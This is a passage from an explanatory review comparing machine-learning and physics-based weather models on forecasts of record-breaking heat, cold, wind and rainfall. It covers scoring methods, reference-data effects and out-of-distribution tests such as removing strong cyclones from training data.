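The hotter ensemble scores very well when the record is broken and very badly when it isn't. If these are the only two outcomes, exaggerating the heat improves the average score only if 43 °C occurs more than about 53% of the time. The colder ensemble, which gives a record no chance, beats the original if 43 °C occurs less than about one time in 12. This is reasonable, since the original gave a 40% chance of passing 40 °C. But when events are rare, a good tail score can therefore come mostly from avoiding false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage over the IFS ensemble, for heat records two days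 ahead, came from cases in which no record was broken.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the forecasters next issued whole distributions centred on the same values as before, and the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking. The extremist scored 0.575, the forecaster who knew nothing 0.019 and the best possible forecaster 0.018. The last two scores differ by only about 5%, so telling a skilful forecast of extremes from an uninformative one requires many cases. In further simulations, statistical tests based on tail-weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

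Researchers have to fix the threshold in advance, from past data. The score is the same for forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so researchers still need the ordinary CRPS. The score also shrinks as the threshold rises, whether or not the forecasts get better, because there is less to add up. Researchers therefore usually report it as the percentage improvement over a reference, such as the IFS ensemble, at the same threshold.

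### Do the forecast probabilities match what happens?

A model can score better than its rival and still give unreliable probabilities. Wessel and colleagues use tail calibration to check whether forecast probabilities of extremes are reliable. It has two conditions. First, over many forecasts, the extreme event should happen as often as the forecasts implied on average. Second, when it does happen, the amounts by which it exceeds the threshold should follow the forecast distribution. For example, if the forecasts imply that half of all new records will beat the old one by more than 1 °C, about half should.

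The forecast-to-observed ratio measures the first condition. It is the average forecast probability of the event divided by the observed frequency, so a value below one means that the model forecasts the event too rarely. Van Velthoven and colleagues define it this way, but Wessel and colleagues divide the observed frequency by the forecast one, so in their results a value above one means that the model forecasts the event too rarely. For record heat three days ahead, they report 1.48 for the IFS ensemble, which inverts to 0.68, or about two-thirds as many records forecast as occurred. Their 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 becomes 1.03, and their 0.72 for the statistically corrected IFS ensemble becomes 1.39.

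A ratio of one between forecast and observed records doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Too many forecast records in the tropics can cancel out too few in Siberia. A model that gives a 2% chance of a record every day has a ratio of one if records fall on 2% of days, but its forecasts don't distinguish the days when a record is likely from the days when it isn't.

A good tail score also doesn't guarantee a ratio near one. Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated two-day forecasts of temperatures at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record. Four learned ensembles all beat the IFS ensemble on the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS, although their ratios ranged from 0.64 to 2.52. The IFS ensemble's ratio was 8.31, so the learned models could score better without having ratios near one. The comparison rests on 28 cases, each a single grid cell at a single time. It also used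 a much higher threshold than Wessel and colleagues did, and ERA5 instead of the HRES analysis as the reference, so the IFS ensemble's 8.31 doesn't contradict its 0.68 for ordinary records.

### Recalibrating single forecasts before scoring them

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each issue a single forecast, which contains no probabilities to score. Comparing their squared error with that of HRES is unfair, because a model trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was, has an advantage over one that was not. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure to turn every model's single forecasts into probability distributions, then scores those distributions.

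For one place, variable and lead time, the procedure pairs a year of forecasts with the observed outcomes. It then gives each forecast a distribution made up of outcomes from that year, mainly those that followed similar forecasts. The only condition is that a higher forecast may never get a lower distribution. Among the sets of distributions that meet this condition, the procedure picks the one with the lowest average CRPS. That average, called the potential CRPS, is the model's score.

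Only the order of the forecasts affects the result. If a model forecasts 35 °C every time the temperature reaches 39 °C, and never otherwise, the procedure corrects the error, so it doesn't worsen the model's score. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues scored four forecasts based on the same information, including the mean, median and 90th percentile of the possible outcomes. Their typical errors ranged from 7.6 to 12.5, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

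In forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days, with ECMWF's analyses as both the starting point and the reference. Pangu-Weather beat HRES on pressure and wind but not on temperature. When the learned models started from ERA5, the ranking for temperature depended on whether the reference was ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses, and recalibration doesn't remove this dependence.

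*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to extremes by replacing the CRPS with the threshold-weighted CRPS. It used 702 forecasts from 2020 at each of 29,040 grid points and took its thresholds from ERA5 for 1979–2019. With ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time. The models' ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary weather to records, so there was no sign that the machine-learning models lost their lead at the extremes.

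The learned models' lead over HRES is less secure than it sounds. In about 97% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, Biegert and colleagues found that no model was significantly better than all the others at forecasting values beyond the local 99th percentile. That 97% includes the 3.4% of combinations in which all the learned models significantly beat HRES but no single one beat all the rest. The learned models also started from ERA5, which isn't available in real time and draws on observations made hours after the forecast starts. When they started from ECMWF's analyses and were scored against those same analyses, GraphCast was still generally ahead of HRES on monthly records, but Pangu-Weather was ahead mainly on record-low pressure and record wind. GraphCast still had some help, because its developers had fine-tuned this version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include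 the test year.

The same group ran a parallel study on records in 2022, with the same starting data and reference for every model. When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES beat Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft. After recalibration, HRES was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The learned models forecast records less often than HRES, so most of their errors were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms. The rankings differed mainly because the forecasts were miscalibrated, and much less because some models were worse at telling which days would be extreme. This fits the idea that single learned forecasts contain useful information about extremes but understate their intensity.

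The method's main weakness is that it fits the recalibration to the same year it scores. If one afternoon in 2020 broke a town's heat record, and the model's highest forecast of the year was for that afternoon, the fitted distribution puts all its weight on the temperature that occurred. The tail score is then a perfect zero, even if the forecast was 3 °C too low. The test is no better at the roughly two-thirds of grid points that had no monthly heat record in 2020. The fitted distributions there contain no value above the threshold, so every model gets a perfect score, even one that forecast a record every week.

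Gneiting and colleagues accept that fitting to the test data makes the models look better than they are. They argue that weather services use better methods than this one, which should roughly offset the advantage. The potential CRPS of HRES was indeed close to the actual CRPS of the IFS ensemble. For extremes, Biegert and colleagues found that GraphCast's recalibrated scores rose and fell with GenCast's actual scores but were slightly too favourable.

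Biegert and colleagues also tried a fairer test, for Pangu-Weather and HRES only, fitting the recalibration to 2018 and 2019 and scoring 2020. The ranking of the two models at the 99th percentile stayed largely the same, but the scores got worse, by a factor of about six for pressure one day ahead. The test could not compare the models on records, because a recalibrated forecast can contain only values from its fitting years. Those years are part of the archive that defines the record, so every new record gets a probability of zero. Both models therefore got identical scores, which depended only on how far the weather exceeded the old record. To give new records a nonzero probability, a recalibration would need an assumption about how the tail continues beyond the data.

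## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The main evidence that learned models underestimate records comes from one study. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics-based model HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three well-known learned models. Two papers disputed this in October 2026. They compared ensembles instead of single forecasts and found that learned models forecast record heat better. All three studies concern forecasts for particular dates, up to ten days ahead.

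### A test on a quarter of a million records

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979–2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month at each of 244,450 land points outside Antarctica. They then searched the midnight and midday UTC readings from 2018 and 2020 for values beyond those limits. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Only about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, and a single heatwave can set hundreds of records at neighbouring points on the same afternoon.

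The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which date from 2022 and 2023 and each produce a single forecast. Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five.

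The learned models also forecast fewer records than ERA5 contained, while HRES forecast about as many as its own analysis contained. The learned models' forecasts were too cold for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data. As the previous sections explained, an ideal conditional-mean forecast shows the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show that a ceiling exists.

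Choosing events by their outcome favours forecasts that exaggerate, so the researchers tested for this bias. In one test, they shifted every forecast up or down by up to 1.5 standard deviations and recorded, for each shift, the share of forecast records that came true and the share of real records that were forecast. A model whose only fault is that its peaks are too low should recover when its forecasts are shifted upwards, but GraphCast still did worse than HRES. In another test, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though the sample was much smaller.

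The result also held in 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when the analysis included only the largest record per month at each point. Redefining records with a moving 31-day window reduced the number of heat records to 90,471 but did not change the ranking.

HRES won even though two details of the design favoured the learned models. The ERA5 states they started from draw on observations made up to nine hours after the forecast begins, against three hours for HRES. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of the "records" were no hotter than temperatures in its training data for the same place. The choice of data used as the truth mattered more than these two details.

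### Temperature rankings depend on the reference data

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the HRES analysis, as is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records from 1979–2019, and measured every model against both references. The table gives the typical temperature error, in °C, of forecasts two days ahead.

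| Model | All days, against ERA5 | All days, against HRES analysis | ERA5 heat records, against ERA5 | Same records, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

All three learned models beat HRES on record heat when measured against ERA5, but HRES beats all three when the same forecasts for the same dates are measured against the HRES analysis. The main test by Zhang and colleagues corresponds to comparing HRES's 0.87 with the learned models' 1.42 to 1.48, which makes HRES look far better.

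Oddly, HRES has a smaller error on record heat (0.87) than on all days (0.96), probably because ERA5 and the HRES analysis differ on which days were records. ERA5 had 7,754 heat records on this grid and the HRES analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both. Picking days because ERA5 was extreme penalises any forecast scored against ERA5, for the reason given in the previous section, but has much less effect on a forecast scored against other data.

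When Zhang and colleagues used the HRES analysis as the reference for every model, HRES performed best. But the HRES analysis comes from the same forecasting system as HRES and shares its biases, just as ERA5 shares biases with the models trained on it. The HRES analysis and ERA5 come from different versions of the IFS, with grids of about 9 km and 31 km respectively. In 2022, monthly temperature peaks over tropical land were about one standard deviation cooler in the HRES analysis than in ERA5, so a model that reproduced ERA5's tropical temperatures perfectly would look too hot against the HRES analysis.

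The test that selects cases by forecast gives the same reversal. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both predicted a heat record, GraphCast's typical error was smaller than HRES's when measured against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C) but larger when measured against the HRES analysis (1.09 °C versus 0.90 °C).

The reference also affects whether the learned models forecast too few records.

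| Source (2020, forecasts two days ahead) | Heat records | Cold records |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 7,754 | 1,084 |
| HRES analysis | 4,102 | 1,214 |
| HRES | 5,489 | 1,066 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 562 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 561 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 694 |

GraphCast forecast half as many heat records as ERA5 contains, but nearly as many as the HRES analysis. Forecasts contain too few cold records compared with either dataset. The shortage grows with lead time in FuXi, which forecast only 19 cold records ten days ahead.

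Wind is the clearest case of underestimation by single forecasts. Two days ahead, the learned models forecast at most half as many wind records as ERA5 contains, and about a quarter as many as the HRES analysis contains. For wind records that occurred, HRES had the smallest error against both references at every lead time that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested. Smoothing would produce this pattern, since it removes more from wind than from temperature. When a learned model and HRES both predicted a wind record, however, the learned model was closer to ERA5.

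### Ensembles on record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same ERA5 data. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in the same article that the three learned models belonged to an "older generation" and that newer models produce probabilities.

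Wessel and colleagues tested two of these newer models on heat over land in 2022, from half a day to five days ahead. They used 64 ensemble members for WeatherNext 2 and 56 for GenCast, which the paper calls WeatherGen. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses and were checked mainly against the HRES analysis. Of the heat records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

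Even an ideal ensemble will miss some extremes. In the bell-shaped example from the previous sections, if 80% of the variance is predictable, all 50 members of an ideal ensemble will be too cold on about 18% of the days that reach three standard deviations above normal. If 95% is predictable, this falls to about 7%. The learned ensembles' miss rates are roughly what a good ensemble would have, and the IFS ensemble's are too high.

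Proper scores, which also penalise false alarms, give the same result. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's and GenCast's was 21% better. Statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble's score by 14%. The learned models' leads were smaller for the hottest tenth of readings, at 23% and 16% respectively. If the models could not forecast beyond their training data, their leads should have shrunk for records.

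The learned ensembles also passed both parts of the tail calibration test. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 forecast heat records only 4–6% too often. The margins by which records were broken closely matched the forecast distribution, with cumulative frequencies differing by less than two percentage points.

The IFS ensemble's main fault was too little spread. At short lead times its spread was only 65–70% of its typical error, when the two should be equal, and most of the outcomes it missed were warmer than forecast. On 19 July 2022, when London, Paris and Brussels all broke their July records, the IFS members for London clustered below the eventual temperature as the day approached, and all of them were still too low twelve hours ahead. GenCast continued to assign substantial probability to temperatures near the correct value. In Brussels both learned ensembles were too hot at first, but their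 later forecasts corrected this.

The results are an imperfect test of extrapolation. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, but Wessel and colleagues defined records against 1979–2017, so some of the 2022 records were less extreme than values already in the model's training data for that place. The lead also varied by region. WeatherNext 2's improvement on records was about 31% in Asia, while GenCast's was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

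Running an older model many times is not enough to get these gains. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made 50-member ensembles from FuXi, GraphCast and a third single-forecast model by adding small disturbances to their starting states. They tried four kinds of disturbance, from simple random noise to patterns designed to grow quickly. These ensembles came closer to the IFS ensemble and the ensemble version of the AIFS but did not match either, and the choice of model mattered more than the kind of disturbance.

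### Beyond the old record

A temperature 0.1 °C above the old record hardly tests extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps, up to two standard deviations above the record. The standard deviation measures how much the monthly maximum at each place varies from year to year. If a town's July record is 38 °C and its July maximum has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the highest threshold is 41 °C. The team compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast (a simpler model trained on the CRPS) and a small version of GenCast. They took the old records from ERA5 for 1979–2021, so every new record was beyond anything the models had trained on for that place and month, unlike in the study by Wessel and colleagues.

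When measured against ERA5, all four learned ensembles forecast heat and cold records better than the IFS ensemble at every lead time from two to ten days. For heat two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% better at the old record and 26–46% better two standard deviations beyond it.

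The larger gains at higher thresholds are less impressive than they look. The number of heat cases fell from 5,129 at the old record to 28 at the highest threshold, and some of the 28 are probably neighbouring grid cells in the same heatwave. Most of the improvement at the highest threshold came from fewer false alarms, as did nearly all of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record. On the heat records that occurred, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's, and on the 28 most extreme cases it scored 18% worse. The forecaster's dilemma favoured the IFS ensemble on those 28, because it predicted such heat about eight times too often.

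The results for cold are better evidence that learned models can forecast events well beyond the record. All four learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on the 203 events at the highest threshold. WeatherNext 2's average tail score on these events was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C.

Unlike the single forecasts, the learned ensembles sometimes predict extreme winds too often. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted winds two standard deviations beyond the record about five times as often as they occurred, and the small GenCast about seven times as often. The small GenCast was also worse than the IFS ensemble on wind records at every lead time. ArchesWeatherGen was the only model that did better than the IFS ensemble on wind at every threshold and lead time.

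Scoring the forecasts against the HRES analysis also changed these results. WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on HRES analyses, stayed ahead of the IFS ensemble on heat records. The other three models, trained only on ERA5, were generally worse than the IFS ensemble at the threshold set by the old record and mostly better at higher thresholds. Wessel and colleagues found that their two models, both adapted to ECMWF's operational analyses, lost most of their advantage on records when scored against ERA5. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all against the HRES analysis.

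### Does the IFS ensemble forecast too many heat records or too few?

The two October papers used different thresholds. One found that the IFS ensemble forecast two-thirds as many heat records as occurred, and the other that it forecast about eight times too much extreme heat. Only 28 of about 4.8 million readings (0.0006%) passed the higher threshold, while the ensemble's average probability was about 0.005%. An ensemble can give ordinary records too low a probability and still forecast too much of the much rarer heat if a few members run much too hot in a few places.

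The time of day also matters. Wessel and colleagues compared each reading with past readings for the same hour, so an unusually warm night counts as a heat record. Their two-thirds figure is for forecasts valid at midnight universal time, when it is night over most of the world's land. Physics-based models have long been poor at simulating the shallow layer of cool air that forms near the ground on calm nights, and the IFS ensemble's frequencies were much better during the day. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record per month for midnight and midday together, so a warm night would rarely count.

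The choice of reference probably explains little of the difference. The HRES analysis contains 21 of the most extreme heat cases on land and ERA5 contains 28, so using the HRES analysis would slightly increase the IFS ensemble's excess. But the thresholds come from ERA5 in both studies, and the IFS has a somewhat different climate. Where the monthly maximum hardly varies from year to year, a constant difference of half a degree can equal a standard deviation or more. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of the learned models' growing lead at higher thresholds may come from this mismatch rather than better forecasts.

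### Checks against weather stations

Comparing forecasts with station measurements avoids choosing between ERA5 and the HRES analysis as the reference, although both use many of the same stations. Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with measurements from 5,778 stations, defining records from each station's history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times.

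These gains are smaller than those measured against the HRES analysis, and all the ensembles missed many more records. At the stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every raw forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. One reason is that a forecast gives an average over a grid cell about 28 km wide, while a thermometer records the temperature at one spot.

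Wessel and colleagues also estimated the scores by treating the disagreement between ERA5 and the HRES analysis as random error in the reference. Under that assumption, the learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble whichever dataset was used as the reference. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with stations, because the two datasets differ systematically over mountains and in the tropics, and the method pools all locations.

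*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) used station data to score single forecasts of selected heatwaves and freezes from 2020 to 2024. It also included days with less extreme weather, so that a model could not score well by always forecasting extremes. On these days, all the learned models forecast temperature better than HRES. During freezes, these models had difficulty predicting the lowest temperatures at longer lead times, which McGovern and colleagues attribute to a warm bias or to low predictability.

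### The 2021 heatwave and other single events

In late June 2021 the temperature in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's national record by 4.6 °C. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet on the three hottest days, using the summer of 2022 as a baseline. The learned models generally did better than HRES in the baseline summer, but during the heatwave HRES had smaller errors up to 6.5 days ahead. Beyond a week all the models did badly. The learned models' errors reached at least three times their baseline level, and HRES's twice its own.

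The result for individual cities was less clear. At the grid points nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had errors similar to those of HRES. HRES did worse than both when temperatures fell sharply as the heatwave ended. Pasche and colleagues also scored each model against its own reference, and the comparison for 2020 showed that the choice of reference can determine the ranking.

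In the station-based scores by McGovern and colleagues, the AIFS was the only learned model to beat HRES on the highest temperature of this heatwave at every lead time. But if they used the AIFS version described by Moldovan and colleagues, which was trained on data up to 2022, its training data included the heatwave. No learned model beat HRES on the overnight low, which matters for health because people recover from the heat at night.

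Pasche and colleagues found the opposite for the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, where they compared forecasts of wind chill, which combines temperature and wind, near College Station. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES, while FourCastNet's errors sometimes exceeded 40 °C at long lead times. When the storm was at its coldest, all the models' longer-range forecasts for the region were too warm. Another study of the freeze, described in a review by Messori and colleagues, found that Microsoft's Aurora matched the American physics-based model one day ahead but was clearly worse a week ahead.

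Learned models underestimated the peaks more consistently in the wind cases. In a test on the European windstorm Poly, described by Messori and colleagues, a learned model called Bris missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre and did worse than a regional physics-based model. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models predicted the track as well as the American model did, but their low-level winds were too weak.

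In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, machine-learning models forecast the front's position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the machine-learning models did not reproduce the front's extremely sharp temperature contrast.

Single events are poor evidence for ranking models, even when the measurements are good. People tend to study the disasters that caught them unprepared, and Pasche and colleagues point out that poor operational forecasts may partly explain why an event did so much damage. That would bias comparisons based on famous disasters against HRES. The forecaster's dilemma instead favours HRES, because its sharper forecasts exaggerate more often.

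### What the 2026 review concludes and leaves out

For ordinary extremes, Messori and colleagues find that learned models mostly forecast temperature better, while physics-based models are usually better at forecasting the peak winds of storms. The learned models' advantage on temperature is clearest in the tropics and weaker at high latitudes. For records, they conclude that physics-based models still forecast better.

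That second conclusion has a narrow basis. Only a few of the 73 papers in the review deal explicitly with records, and the two main ones, by Zhang and colleagues and by Pasche and colleagues, share three authors and tested single forecasts. The review's only ensemble result on a record event is evidence against the conclusion. During the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, a machine-learning ensemble gave better probabilities than ECMWF's, although the averages of both ensembles were too cool in the northeast.

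Messori and colleagues searched for papers on 30 October 2026 but excluded preprints, which left out both of that month's replies. They mention contrasting results in unpublished work and say that the field largely lacks independent evaluations of learned ensembles. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues, who did not develop the models, have now provided two. But both evaluations rely mainly on the weather of 2022, so a year with different heatwaves could change the ranking.

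## Events unlike anything in the training data

A local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. GraphCast can draw on such examples because it uses the same network weights everywhere, so training on hot Spanish afternoons also affects its forecasts for Denmark. This may be one reason the learned ensembles still outperformed the IFS ensemble on record heat.

Weather can also be unfamiliar without breaking a record. Suppose strong southerly winds in some desert have always been dry, and humid air has always come with light winds. A strong, humid southerly wind would then be new there, even if neither its speed nor its humidity broke a record.

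Defining exactly when a weather map counts as new is hard. Under one strict definition, a map is new if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that no weighted average of past maps would reproduce it. GraphCast was trained on about 57,000 maps of 235 million numbers each, and averages of so few maps can reproduce practically no other map, so each day's weather is new by this definition. Researchers use a looser term, "gray swan", for an extreme that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one.

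### What a network does outside its training range

Training adjusts a network only where there are data. Many simple networks are made up of straight-line pieces, and beyond the last data point they extend the last piece in a straight line. If the true rule is *y* = *x*² and the training data cover *x* from 0 to 10, such a network ends with a slope of about 20, so at *x* = 15 it gives about 200 instead of 225. If the true curve flattened out after 10, the same network's output would be too high. Its output has no built-in ceiling, but the size and direction of its error depend on how the true curve behaves outside the training range. Weather models are far larger and rescale their values between layers, so researchers have to test how they behave outside that range.

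Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, tested how neural networks forecast conditions missing from their training data. They used the Lorenz63 system, three equations whose chaotic solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. The same equations apply in both wings. A network trained on both wings predicted the next small time step with errors mostly below 0.03, in units scaled to the data. When they trained it on only one wing, its error in the other was about 0.7, and its forecasts there pointed back towards the wing in the training data. Leaving only the tip of a wing out of the training data did much less damage. Errors in the tip were about ten times those elsewhere, but the forecasts were still usable.

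Scher and Messori concluded that the network had learned a separate rule for each region instead of the equations behind all of them. Their networks did better with Lorenz95, a system of 40 points around a circle that all follow the same equation, and could handle states missing from their training data. This is probably because this kind of network applies the same weights at all 40 points, so what it learns at one point also applies to the others. GraphCast shares weights between places in a similar way.

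### Removing the strongest tropical cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did the same with a real weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They tested whether FourCastNet could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) after training only on weaker ones. They measured strength by the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 on the five-step wind scale. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

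Researchers prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and trained five networks from scratch on each, 25 in all. Each network then forecast the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023 from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | States left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Fairly good, but consistently too weak |
| Random cut | A random quarter, sparing those with strong cyclones | About as good |
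| No strong cyclones | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Stall at about 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Those with such pressures in that basin | Many western Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressures in that basin | Better in the North Atlantic than with no strong cyclones at all |

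The difference was large for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on complete or randomly cut data took Lee below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened Lee at first, then slowly strengthened it again, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, these networks deepened a moderate storm for about a day, then deepened it more slowly as it approached 988 hPa. They weakened storms that were already below 988 hPa at the start.

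The usual scores did not show this failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and Category 1 and 2 storms. Blurring can't explain the failure, because all 25 networks had the same design and training objective.

The reduced data still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour and midlatitude storms from the contrast between warm and cold air, so pressure and wind are related differently. In the tropics, winds get much stronger as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, while in the midlatitudes low pressure often comes with light winds.

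Building physical laws into the training might not help much. In a strong cyclone, the inward pressure force roughly balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Storms in ERA5 keep this balance, but FourCastNet's storms broke it within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on complete data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, yet they still forecast Category 5 storms.

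The experiment's design probably makes the failure look worse than it would be for a storm that is missing by chance. To remove a state below 988 hPa, Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two states before it, so the only storms left at 990 hPa were those that did not drop below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. A network can learn from these the false rule that storms stop strengthening at that point, which is where the forecasts slowed down. A real archive has few storms near its limit, so a network trained on it would learn that rule much more weakly. This objection applies less to the forecasts that began with a storm already below 988 hPa, and they failed too.

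Sun and colleagues also tested only one model, from 2022. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they did not retrain any. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three newer ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that Google had fine-tuned on HRES analyses outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the result is not evidence that they could forecast such storms without having trained on them.

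A result from October 2026, however, suggests that a model can generate storms more extreme than those in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates whole rainstorms instead of forecasting a given date. When its developers withheld the most extreme storms from training, the model still generated many storms in the withheld range of duration and peak rainfall, extending towards the longest and most intense ones. This is an easier task than FourCastNet's, because StormGen can make many attempts and doesn't have to predict that a particular storm will strengthen on a particular day. Estimating return levels would also require the model to generate storms as often as they occur in reality.

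### Learning from another ocean

The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one basin did much better. They correctly forecast that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, from both moderate and strong starting states. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong cyclones from that basin was about as good as the one trained on the complete data. It was worse on the other ten, perhaps because about half of the strong cyclones in the complete data were from the western Pacific.

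Sun and colleagues later called this translocation. A model translocates when it forecasts an event that is unprecedented in one place by learning from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. To extrapolate, it must forecast an event stronger than any it learned from. FourCastNet showed some translocation but no useful extrapolation from Category 2 to Category 5.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

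Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, on 16 April 2024 (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). One station elsewhere in the country measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. The peak in ERA5 is lower, at 60 mm in 12 hours, because it is an average over a 100 km-wide box around the city. The highest such value in the training data was 33 mm.

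Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, tested three learned models that each issue a single forecast. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm, but their totals for the storm were about 10% and 15% too low, respectively. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. All three models could therefore forecast more than the local maximum of 33 mm, and blurring probably explains most of FuXi's shortfall. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

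The rain in Dubai came from a midlatitude storm system that had moved unusually far south. Near the ground, neither the humidity nor the southerly wind was unprecedented for Dubai, but both were high, and together they carried more moisture northwards than in any earlier case there. Elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

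To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data. They limited rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area to 30 mm in 12 hours and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The peak in GraphCast's forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm. It should have stayed the same if the model had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. The forecast wind and pressure patterns were still right, and global accuracy hardly changed over 72 test dates.

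This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on data from other regions, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. The altered data included very moist storms with rainfall falsely capped at 30 mm, so the model was trained to predict too little rain from such storms. A fairer test would leave the heavy storms out altogether, as the cyclone experiment did, but that would have required training GraphCast from scratch, which was too expensive.

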